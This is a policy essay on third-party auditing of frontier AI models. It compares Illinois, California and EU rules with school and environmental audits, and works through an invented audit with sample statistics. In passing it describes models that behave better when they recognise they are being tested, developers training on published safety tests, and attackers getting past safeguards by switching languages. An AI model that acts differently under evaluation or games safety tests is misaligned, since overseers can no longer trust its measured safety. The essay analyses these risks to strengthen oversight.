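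CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The report is more tentative about who should choose the auditors, recommending only that the state "consider" assigning evaluations to them, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution audits. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them.

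The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and giving the state power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would widen the price gap between thorough and cheap audits, so it could slightly discourage the deeper work the report calls for.

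These are recommendations, and California's legislature could not take up new bills until it returned on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with lawmakers on incident reporting and shutdown powers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had just won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Congress may also create a national system. In 2026 two federal legislators, one from each party, circulated a draft "Great American AI Act" that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. A separate bill, the Frontier Act, would write testing requirements into federal law, and members of both parties support it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Virginia has ordered a study of whether verification organisations would work in the state.

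### Outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois. The Act has no revenue threshold. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

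The Act does not require a yearly audit like the one the Digital Services Act imposes on large platforms, and its main text does not require testers to be outsiders. The expectation of outside testing comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

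Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

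The code gives outside evaluators more practical help than the Illinois Act. Developers have to give them adequate access to the model, information, time and resources. Developers also can't store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the test.

A developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. The code calls for publishing only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

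Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. For these evaluations it can request access to the model and its source code. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

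The maximum fine in the European Union is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined this much for refusing access or for breaching its other duties. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

### The three systems compared

The table sets out how the rules passed by November 2026 settle the five design choices.

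| | Illinois, from 2028 | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider examines | Compliance with the developer's framework and other duties in section 10; internal controls | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to have an audit | The model's systemic risks, under the code |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | The developer's framework and transparency reports | A summary, where necessary |
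| Largest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, if higher |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer; the Commission for its own evaluations |
| What the developer knows in advance | The criteria, most of which it wrote | The criteria, most of which it wrote | The kinds of risk, but not necessarily the test questions |

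Of the three, only Illinois requires an audit every year, and people there will probably see more of the auditor's findings than people in the EU do. The EU gives its regulator far more information and power than Illinois does. A developer that operates in both places could therefore publish an audit of its paperwork in Illinois and send the results of its most important safety tests privately to the EU regulator.

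Audits under the different laws could also duplicate one another. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits written for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois defers only to federal law. An auditor could still reuse much of the evidence in several reports, since the American frameworks cover nearly the same subjects.

### Whether enough auditors exist

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that registering auditors without them would produce uneven work and "breed distrust". The Illinois Act has the same difficulty, since it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that accountants have spent decades defining for company balance sheets but that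 nobody has yet defined for frontier AI frameworks.

A supporter from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, replied at the hearing that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. This is a reason to want audits, but it doesn't show that enough people can do them. A better reply is that the first laws require few audits. Illinois requires them only of companies with both a very large model and revenue above $500 million, and those companies have until 2028 to find an auditor. A guaranteed market also gives new firms a reason to train staff, whereas companies can drop voluntary pledges before those firms benefit from the training.

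The large accounting firms could quickly ease the shortage of auditors, as they did for platform audits in Europe. They know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois law requires, but they have less experience testing whether a model can conceal its goals. If the law moves from compliance audits to safety tests, as the California report proposes, the shortage will be more serious.

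### Compliance audit or safety test

A compliance audit addresses a clear question. If a developer promised to test every major model for its ability to help make biological weapons, an auditor can establish whether it did. Two competent auditors should usually agree, and a court can enforce the result. Safety is much harder to assess, and the developer can dispute whether the test's tasks, set-up and threshold were right.

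A company can comply fully with its framework even if the framework allows too much risk. The Illinois Act also discourages firm commitments, because a developer can be penalized for breaking a commitment but not for leaving it out. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to replace "we will" with "we may" wherever possible. Existing frameworks could therefore become vaguer before the first audits in 2028, and auditors would then report good compliance with less demanding rules.

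Customers, journalists and rival companies can criticise vague frameworks because the frameworks are public, but this is unlikely to be enough, since few outsiders can judge a threshold for hacking ability from a framework alone. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as the step that follows disclosure. That order makes sense because an auditor can't verify commitments that nobody has written down. A state minimum would then limit how far a company could weaken its commitments.

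### Redaction and public knowledge

Developers have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as which questions bypass a model's safeguards or how they protect its weights. Auditors may also learn more if developers trust them to keep secrets.

The problem in Illinois is that a company decides what to remove from a document about its own conduct. It could call an embarrassing passage a trade secret, and readers would see only a general reason for the removal. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules, but would have to suspect an improper cut without having seen the removed text.

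Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. This would discourage careless audits without requiring full publication, because the second evaluator could read the report under the same duty of confidentiality. Another remedy, suggested by the EU's arrangement, is to give the regulator the full report and the public a shorter one. An official who has read both can tell whether the cuts protect the public or the company.

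### Whether a finding should block a release

None of the three systems lets an auditor block a model's release. In Illinois, a developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, and the yearly audit may come months later. The European code commits developers to holding back a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the developer decides whether they are. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and the California report would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

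The argument for a block is that a fine comes too late. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order can recall every copy. Penalties of a few million dollars are also unlikely to make a developer delay a product that could earn billions.

Test error is a serious objection to blocking models based on their test scores. Suppose the law blocks any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would be blocked by chance nearly one time in five, and one with a true rate of 55 per cent would escape the block about one time in seven. The threat of a block would also give developers more reason to train for the test. An auditor that the company had chosen and paid would face far more pressure if its verdict could cancel a launch, and voters could not remove an auditor that used this power badly.

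Leaving the decision to a public authority would answer the last of these objections. The auditor would supply evidence, and the authority could order a temporary hold that the developer could challenge in court. A hold is easiest to defend when the developer has skipped a required test or refused the auditor access, because the facts are clear and the developer can fix the problem. A hold based on a test result needs a wider margin for error and probably a second test.

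Even a strong power over releases would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved was internal. The California report's proposal to verify models during training and development would cover such cases, but an authority would then need the power to stop tests and training runs as well as launches.

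## What the cases have in common, and an audit cycle worked through

The table compares the main cases ("SD" means standard deviations). It omits the Illinois audits, which start in 2028 and have no results yet.

| Case | What is tested | What is published | Consequence of a bad result | Who picks the tester | Known in advance | Gaming observed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
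| No Child Left Behind | Reading and maths | Pass rates by group | Escalating sanctions | The state | Content and format | Focus on pupils near the pass mark in some places | Fourth-grade maths up 0.23 SD on the federal check test; no reliable change in reading |
| Texas state test, 1990s | School subjects, including reading and maths | Scores and past questions | No graduation; poor staff evaluations | The state | Near-copies of the questions | Probable coaching on repeated questions | Reading up 0.31 to 0.49 SD, but only 0.13 to 0.15 on the federal test |
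| English league tables | National exams | Each school's results | Fewer pupils and less money | The school, among exam boards | Which grades and courses count | Easier qualifications; focus on borderline pupils | Ending the tables in Wales cost pupils about 0.09 SD |
| Ofsted inspections | Teaching, safety, management | Grades and a report | Government intervention | The state | Criteria; about a day's notice | None found in a study of primary schools | Secondary results up about 0.10 SD after a narrow fail |
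| Gujarat pollution audits | Smoke and waste water | Nothing; the regulator gets the report | Closure or a power cut, mostly for the worst plants | The plant; in the experiment, chance | Date and legal limits | False readings just under the limit | New system cut false reports by about 80% and pollution by 0.21 SD |
| European car tests | Fuel use and CO2 | A figure for each model | Fines and higher taxes | The carmaker | Every detail of the drive | Taped seams; engines tuned to the test | Gap between test and road rose from 12–20% to almost 55% |
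| US bank stress tests | Losses in a hypothetical recession | Each bank's result | A larger capital buffer | The Federal Reserve | The scenario; for years, only an outline of the models | Not measured | Losses in 2013 almost fully predicted those in 2014 |
| New York hiring-tool audits | Selection rates by group | Impact ratios | None for a low ratio | The employer | The formula | Possible withholding of poor results | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
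| Digital Services Act audits | Platforms' legal duties | A conclusion on each duty | No automatic penalty | The platform | The duties and the platform's own benchmarks | One platform changed auditor after criticism | Negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, cause unclear |
| AI benchmarks | Tasks of many kinds | Scores the developer chooses | Lost sales and prestige | The developer | Often the questions | Publishing the best of many versions | Some models scored up to 8% lower on new questions |

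Researchers found exaggerated results in most of the cases where they could measure the same thing a second time, such as with repeat readings in Gujarat and fuel cards in Europe. The official results alone would seldom have proved the exaggeration. Nobody has yet made such a second measurement for online platforms. Researchers tend to look for gaming where they already suspect it, so the table may overstate how common it is.

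Performance often improved, though by less than reported. Texas pupils learned more maths, and European cars used somewhat less fuel. Koretz and Béguin, who designed tests to detect score inflation, accept that a system can do far more good than harm even if it distorts behaviour.

An audit finding needs to reach somebody who will act on it, which helps explain why some of the cases seem to contradict each other. Publication improved results in England, where schools couldn't keep their results out of the official tables. It changed little in New York, where an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its software and publish nothing. Extra inspections did little in Gujarat, where the regulator rarely punished the moderate violations they found. English schools improved after failing an inspection, because a failing grade put them under immediate pressure.

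Gaming also puts honest competitors at a disadvantage. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* summarises Daniel Koretz's argument that schools that refuse to cut corners risk looking worse than those that do. An AI developer that keeps a published safety test out of its training data faces the same risk.

Tests stay predictable partly because examiners want to compare one year with the next. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) imagines a city that gives its pupils an entirely new maths test two years running. If scores rise, examiners can't tell whether the pupils have improved or the second test was easier. They therefore repeat some questions, often a fifth or more of the previous test, or try new ones out beforehand. Because repeated questions invite coaching, Neal concludes that schools need two separate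 tests. A low-stakes test would repeat questions to track achievement, and a high-stakes test would use new questions in varied formats to judge teachers.

### Which school findings carry over to AI

No Child Left Behind covered more than 90,000 schools, but a regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of companies. The best estimates of what sanctions achieve compare many schools on either side of a pass mark, which isn't possible with ten developers. *Assessments in Education* (2022) describes another check that needs many results, in which unusually few scores just below a cut-off and unusually many just above it suggest manipulation. Comparing models instead of companies helps only a little. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of AI models, notes that the usual methods for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give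 a false alarm 5 per cent of the time gives one 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

The findings on conflicts of interest do carry over, and the small number of clients makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues report that in other industries, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each. But a regulator with few companies to oversee can examine each one in depth.

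Developers can train a model on an entire published test, whereas a pupil can memorise only part of one. The finding that scores rise most on predictable questions therefore applies more strongly to AI. Some other school findings don't transfer to AI. Greater stamina raised scores towards the end of Chicago's tests, but a model that answers each question separately doesn't tire. Pupils may make less effort on a test that doesn't count. The nearest equivalent in AI is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and can behave better than usual as a result.

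A model can also answer thousands of questions, so an AI test can be both demanding and broad. Asking the same question repeatedly helps less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variation between questions + variation between answers to the same question / runs per question) / number of questions

Extra runs reduce only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, running each one twice cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because a model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, points out.

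Schools change slowly enough for yearly tests and sanctions that escalate over six years, but AI developers can replace a model within weeks. An average over two or three years, which American law allowed for schools, would include results from models the developer no longer offers. Yearly comparisons remain useful for things that change slowly, such as whether the safety staff have enough authority.

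Some AI results are too dangerous to publish in full. But the Welsh evidence is about publishing scores, not exam questions, and an AI regulator could similarly publish how often the safeguards failed while withholding the requests that got past them. Releasing questions has drawbacks even in schools. Chalkbeat's *Making state tests public may also make them easier, experts say* (2009) reports that testing experts saw benefits in publishing many questions but also a risk that exams would become easier.

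AI has no stable, low-stakes test like NAEP, the federal test that researchers used to check state results. The closest equivalents are tests by bodies such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier, according to its developer's figures. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed more like a model released eight months earlier. The two sets of tests cover different content, so score inflation doesn't account for all of the six-month difference. If CAISI's results start to affect sales or legal duties, developers will also have a reason to prepare for its tests.

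Koretz and Béguin propose building audit items into the main test instead of running a separate check test. This should work better for AI than for schools. A school examiner who includes these items from the first year has to guess what teachers will coach. One who adds them later can target coaching that has already happened, but can't find out how earlier pupils would have answered them. An AI developer can keep last year's model, so the auditor can write a completely new test and give it to the old and new models on the same day. This also removes Neal's reason for repeating questions.

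### An invented audit

The company, models and figures in this example are invented. Calder sells a chatbot, and the law requires a yearly audit of the safeguards that stop it from helping with serious crimes. A public agency picks the auditor at random from an accredited list and assigns it for three years. The auditor receives a fixed fee, funded by a levy on developers. The agency might assign a weaker auditor than Calder would have hired, which is a real risk while so few organisations can do the work. The agency should draw only from groups with proven skill in the risks concerned, and let them bring in specialists.

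The auditor first defines what the test should measure, which is how often the chatbot, as the public uses it, gives real help to someone planning serious harm. Koretz and Béguin distinguish between how much a part of a test affects the score and how much it matters to the conclusion. Suppose 180 of the 200 requests in Calder's published test are in English, but 40 per cent of the chatbot's users write in other languages. A 10-point improvement in English raises the score by 9 points, while a 10-point improvement in all the other languages raises it by only 1. Calder can therefore get a high score while neglecting the other languages.

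The auditor writes 200 new requests with a better mix of languages and topics, and Calder agrees not to store them or train on them. The auditor hides distinctive strings of text among the requests, which could later reveal whether a model has been trained on them. Before running any tests, the auditor gives the agency a written plan that fixes the set-up and what counts as a failure, because an auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend these precautions.

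The auditor also runs 200 harmless requests on similar subjects to catch a chatbot that refuses everything. The line between harmless and harmful is a matter of judgement, so two experts grade each doubtful answer separately and the auditor reports how often they disagree.

Here are the shares of safe answers to the harmful requests:

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test, 200 items | 80% | 96% | 16 points |
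| Held-out test, 200 items | 79% | 85% | 6 points |

The excess gain on the published test, which is the auditor's estimate of score inflation, is 16 − 6 = 10 points. Each of the four percentages has its own uncertainty. If the items are independent, the standard error of the excess gain is:

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.96 × 0.04/200 + 0.79 × 0.21/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.0496, or about 5 points

The 95 per cent interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 4.96, or from about 0.3 to 19.7 points. The auditor may conclude that the published test probably exaggerates the improvement, but the exaggeration could be trivial or could account for the whole gain. The current failure rates may matter more to the public. The new model gave an unsafe answer to one harmful request in 25 on the published test and about one in seven on the held-out test.

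Both models answered the same questions, so the auditor can narrow the interval by comparing them item by item, as Miller recommends. Suppose that on the held-out test the new model corrected 20 of the old model's failures and introduced 8 new ones, and that on the published test it corrected 34 and introduced 2. These counts leave both gains unchanged, but the interval for the excess shrinks to between 2.5 and 17.5 points. The held-out gain of 6 points can also now be distinguished from chance.

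Items that resemble each other have the opposite effect. *GYROval* gives the standard correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + correlation within groups × (items per group − 1)

If the 200 requests in each test are 40 requests in five wordings each, and the correlation within groups is 0.5, the design effect is 3. Each test then carries about as much information as 67 independent items. The interval, calculated without the item-by-item comparison, widens to between −7 and 27 points, so the auditor can no longer say that any inflation occurred. On one reading test that Miller examined, correcting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

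### What the gap can prove

The gap doesn't prove that Calder cheated, because copies of the published test may have reached the training data by accident, or Calder may have trained the model on similar requests in good faith. The auditor can investigate by rewording the 200 published requests without changing what they ask for. If the score drops from 96 to about 85 per cent, the model has probably learned the wording. If it stays near 96, the model has probably learned to handle those subjects, which is narrow optimisation.

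The new model's 6-point rise on the held-out test is not enough to confirm its 16-point rise on the published test, though Calder might argue otherwise because both scores improved. An official panel made a similar argument after No Child Left Behind became law, concluding that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's own test. Koretz and Béguin reject the panel's reasoning. Differences in format usually don't affect what people take a score to mean, so a gain that disappears in a new format is a reason to doubt the score. This applies to Calder's model because criminals won't stick to the wording of the published test.

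### How many items would settle it

Even if the true inflation were 10 points, an auditor with 200 independent items in each test would detect it only about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the auditor needs:

items in each test = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.492 / 0.10² ≈ 390

In the standard error, 0.492 is the sum of the four p(1 − p) terms. Detecting inflation of 5 points would take about 1,540 items in each test, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. Measuring the inflation to within 5 points would take about 760. If the published test must stay at 200 items, the auditor needs about 1,040 held-out items to detect inflation of 10 points. These numbers assume that items are independent and that the auditor doesn't compare results item by item, which would reduce the number of items needed.

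Writing so many new items is expensive, and the developer can't check secret items for mistakes. The second problem is serious because OpenAI found faults in most of the hard programming problems it examined. After the test, Calder should be able to visit a secure room to inspect and challenge the items it failed, and the report should record its objections. The auditor then retires those items. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* describes a similar remedy in New York State, where officials asked the test publisher to cover more of each subject and make the tests less predictable.

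Telling the developer exactly what the test will contain can also make economic sense. *Assessments in Education* cites Edward Lazear's argument that strong incentives to teach to the test may still be the most efficient choice when costs are very high. If Calder can afford to fix only a few weaknesses, a published list ensures that it fixes the ones listed. This supports publishing a short list of absolute requirements, such as refusing to help make nerve gas. The held-out items can then cover the many unlisted requests.

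### What the public report contains

The auditor expands the held-out test to 1,000 new items, and the new model gives safe answers to 85 per cent of them. The public report breaks the result down:

| Condition | Items | Safe answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: cyberattacks | 400 | 88% | ± 3 points |
| Risk: fraud | 400 | 86% | ± 3 points |
| Risk: weapons | 200 | 77% | ± 6 points |
| Language: English | 500 | 91% | ± 3 points |
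| Language: Spanish | 250 | 84% | ± 5 points |
| Language: Swahili | 250 | 74% | ± 5 points |
| User: under 18 | 300 | 85% | ± 4 points |
| User: adult | 700 | 85% | ± 3 points |
| Safeguards: filter on | 1,000 | 85% | ± 2 points |
| Safeguards: filter off | 1,000 | 61% | ± 3 points |

The overall figure alone would have hidden the 17-point gap between English and Swahili. The last row shows how much protection would remain if an attacker got round Calder's filter, a separate program that screens the model's answers. The table can't give a precise figure for every combination of topic and language. For instance, if only 50 of the weapons requests are in Swahili, the margin of error for that combination is more than 10 points.

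The report lists the company's own scores beside the auditor's. CAISI used both kinds of result in its public assessment of the abilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that scores need an explicit check on their credibility. The auditor also states the version tested, the access it had and the conditions under which the findings expire. It words its conclusions narrowly, as in an example from Brundage and colleagues that begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence".

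Journalists and customers will probably want one overall grade as well. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* extends earlier warnings about high-stakes tests to scores calculated from other scores. An overall safety grade would be such a score, so it would need its own evidence that it tracks harm. The public report therefore gives no overall grade, although this makes the report harder to read.

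Detailed results can also help attackers, who in this case could learn from them to write in Swahili. The agency can delay publishing a dangerous row for 60 days while Calder repairs the weakness. If Calder can't repair it, publishing the row would warn users but also help attackers, and the agency may have no good option.

### False alarms and clean results

The report's ten rows create the same problem as a school's many targets. Suppose the auditor tests each row against a minimum standard, with a 5 per cent chance of failing a result that is really good enough. If the rows were independent, the chance that a sound product would fail at least one would be:

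1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The rows overlap because they sort the same requests in different ways. The true chance is therefore probably lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent.

The auditor could cut each row's false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, which brings the overall rate back to about 5 per cent, but it would then need roughly 90 per cent more items to catch real failures as often. Alternatively, it could retest any failing row with new items and count only a second failure. A sound product would then fail at least one row in about 2.5 per cent of audits. Retesting would miss some real failures, because if each test catches a real failure 80 per cent of the time, both catch it only 64 per cent of the time. The auditor should publish the first result as provisional, so that users know about the possible problem, and reserve sanctions for confirmed failures.

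A clean result also leaves room for failures. Suppose the auditor makes 300 independent requests for help with a biological weapon and gets no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the auditor can say with about 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. At a 1 per cent failure rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs.

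The runs also have to differ enough from one another. If the auditor sends 30 requests ten times each, and the model always responds to the same request in the same way, the results provide only 30 independent observations and the limit is nearly 10 per cent. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, so the auditor should add an unscripted attempt by experts to break the safeguards. The auditor should report this attempt separately because its result can't be turned into a failure rate, although finding even one serious flaw is important.

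### What to withhold, and from whom

The public gets the figures, an outline of the methods, and a list of every cut with the reason for it. Calder's board and the agency get the full report, including the requests that succeeded. Calder's engineers see the failures they have to repair, but nobody at Calder sees the unused items. Other accredited auditors can read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and repeat part of the work.

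Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair, with arbitration for disputes over cuts. In this example, the agency has the full report and makes the final decision on cuts instead. It might be too cautious, since officials are blamed for a report that leaks something useful to a terrorist but rarely for an uninformative one. The agency would also hold dangerous material from every developer, which would make it a target for spies. It should therefore keep the most sensitive items at the auditors' secure sites and inspect them there.

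### When to audit

The auditor reviews Calder's security, staffing and decision-making once a year. A new model, a major change to the safeguards or a serious incident triggers a shorter review within days. Software also runs a small random sample of held-out items every week, because the company can change the product without announcing a new model.

Running the full audit on every release would be expensive and slow. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest assurance level and $1 million or more at the next, though they consider these figures very uncertain. An audit at the second level takes months, so Calder might have replaced the model before the report appeared.

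Nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a review, and Calder could split a big change into several small ones. The auditor should therefore compare each release with the last audited version, not with the release before it. If the trigger is a 5-point rise on a test of hacking ability, the third 2-point rise in a row would trigger a review. Calder would also have to file a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. According to Gasser and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration uses such plans for AI-based medical devices.

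Reviews could also delay urgent repairs, so Calder can release a repair immediately and have it tested afterwards, as long as it doesn't add new abilities or loosen a safeguard.

The tests also need review. Gasser and colleagues list signs that a test is becoming less useful, including a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that improve while real-world results don't. Calder's 96 per cent on the published test could be an example of the first sign.

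### Making compliance pay

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of being penalised × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose Calder would gain $40 million by launching six weeks early without the required review, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught and penalised. The penalty would have to exceed $160 million to deter it. Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation has an expected cost of only $250,000. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which has an expected cost of $150 million, so it would deter Calder if regulators were willing to impose it.

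A government may hesitate to impose a huge fine on an important employer. Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter violations. If Calder had a 5 per cent chance of being penalised, its penalty would have to exceed $800 million, compared with $160 million at 25 per cent. The state could raise the chance through unannounced checks and rewards for whistleblowers. The risk to Calder's reputation is a further deterrent, but a company under severe competitive pressure might accept it.

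Concealment needs a separate and heavier sanction. Suppose an honest bad result would cost Calder $10 million in repairs and delays, and hiding it would have a one-in-five chance of discovery. If Calder is caught, it pays the $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. Hiding the result is the worse choice for Calder only if:

0.2 × ($10 million + concealment penalty) > $10 million

The concealment penalty therefore has to exceed $40 million. If the law also imposes a $10 million fine for a bad score, reporting the score honestly costs the company $20 million, and the concealment penalty has to exceed $80 million. For each dollar added to the punishment for a bad score, the concealment penalty must rise by four dollars to keep companies from having a reason to hide what they find.

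A confirmed bad result should therefore lead first to a repair plan with a deadline and a retest. Calder pays a daily fine if it misses the deadline, and the agency can order a temporary halt if the weakness is severe. Calder faces the heavy penalty at once if it destroys records, trains on held-out items or gives the auditor a special version of the model. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor assumes the worst about what it couldn't examine, a practice that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing.

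Treating bad scores leniently might encourage carelessness. Calder could release a weak product, report the failures honestly and repair them only when told to, while users bore the risk. The law can limit this by raising the fine when the same weakness returns, and by leaving victims free to sue.

Concealment can also be hard to distinguish from poor record-keeping. Fast-growing companies lose records accidentally, and a $40 million penalty for a missing file would be unjust. The law should list the records every developer must keep and make losing one a minor violation. The state would then have to prove intent before imposing the heavy penalty, which will let some dishonest companies escape it.
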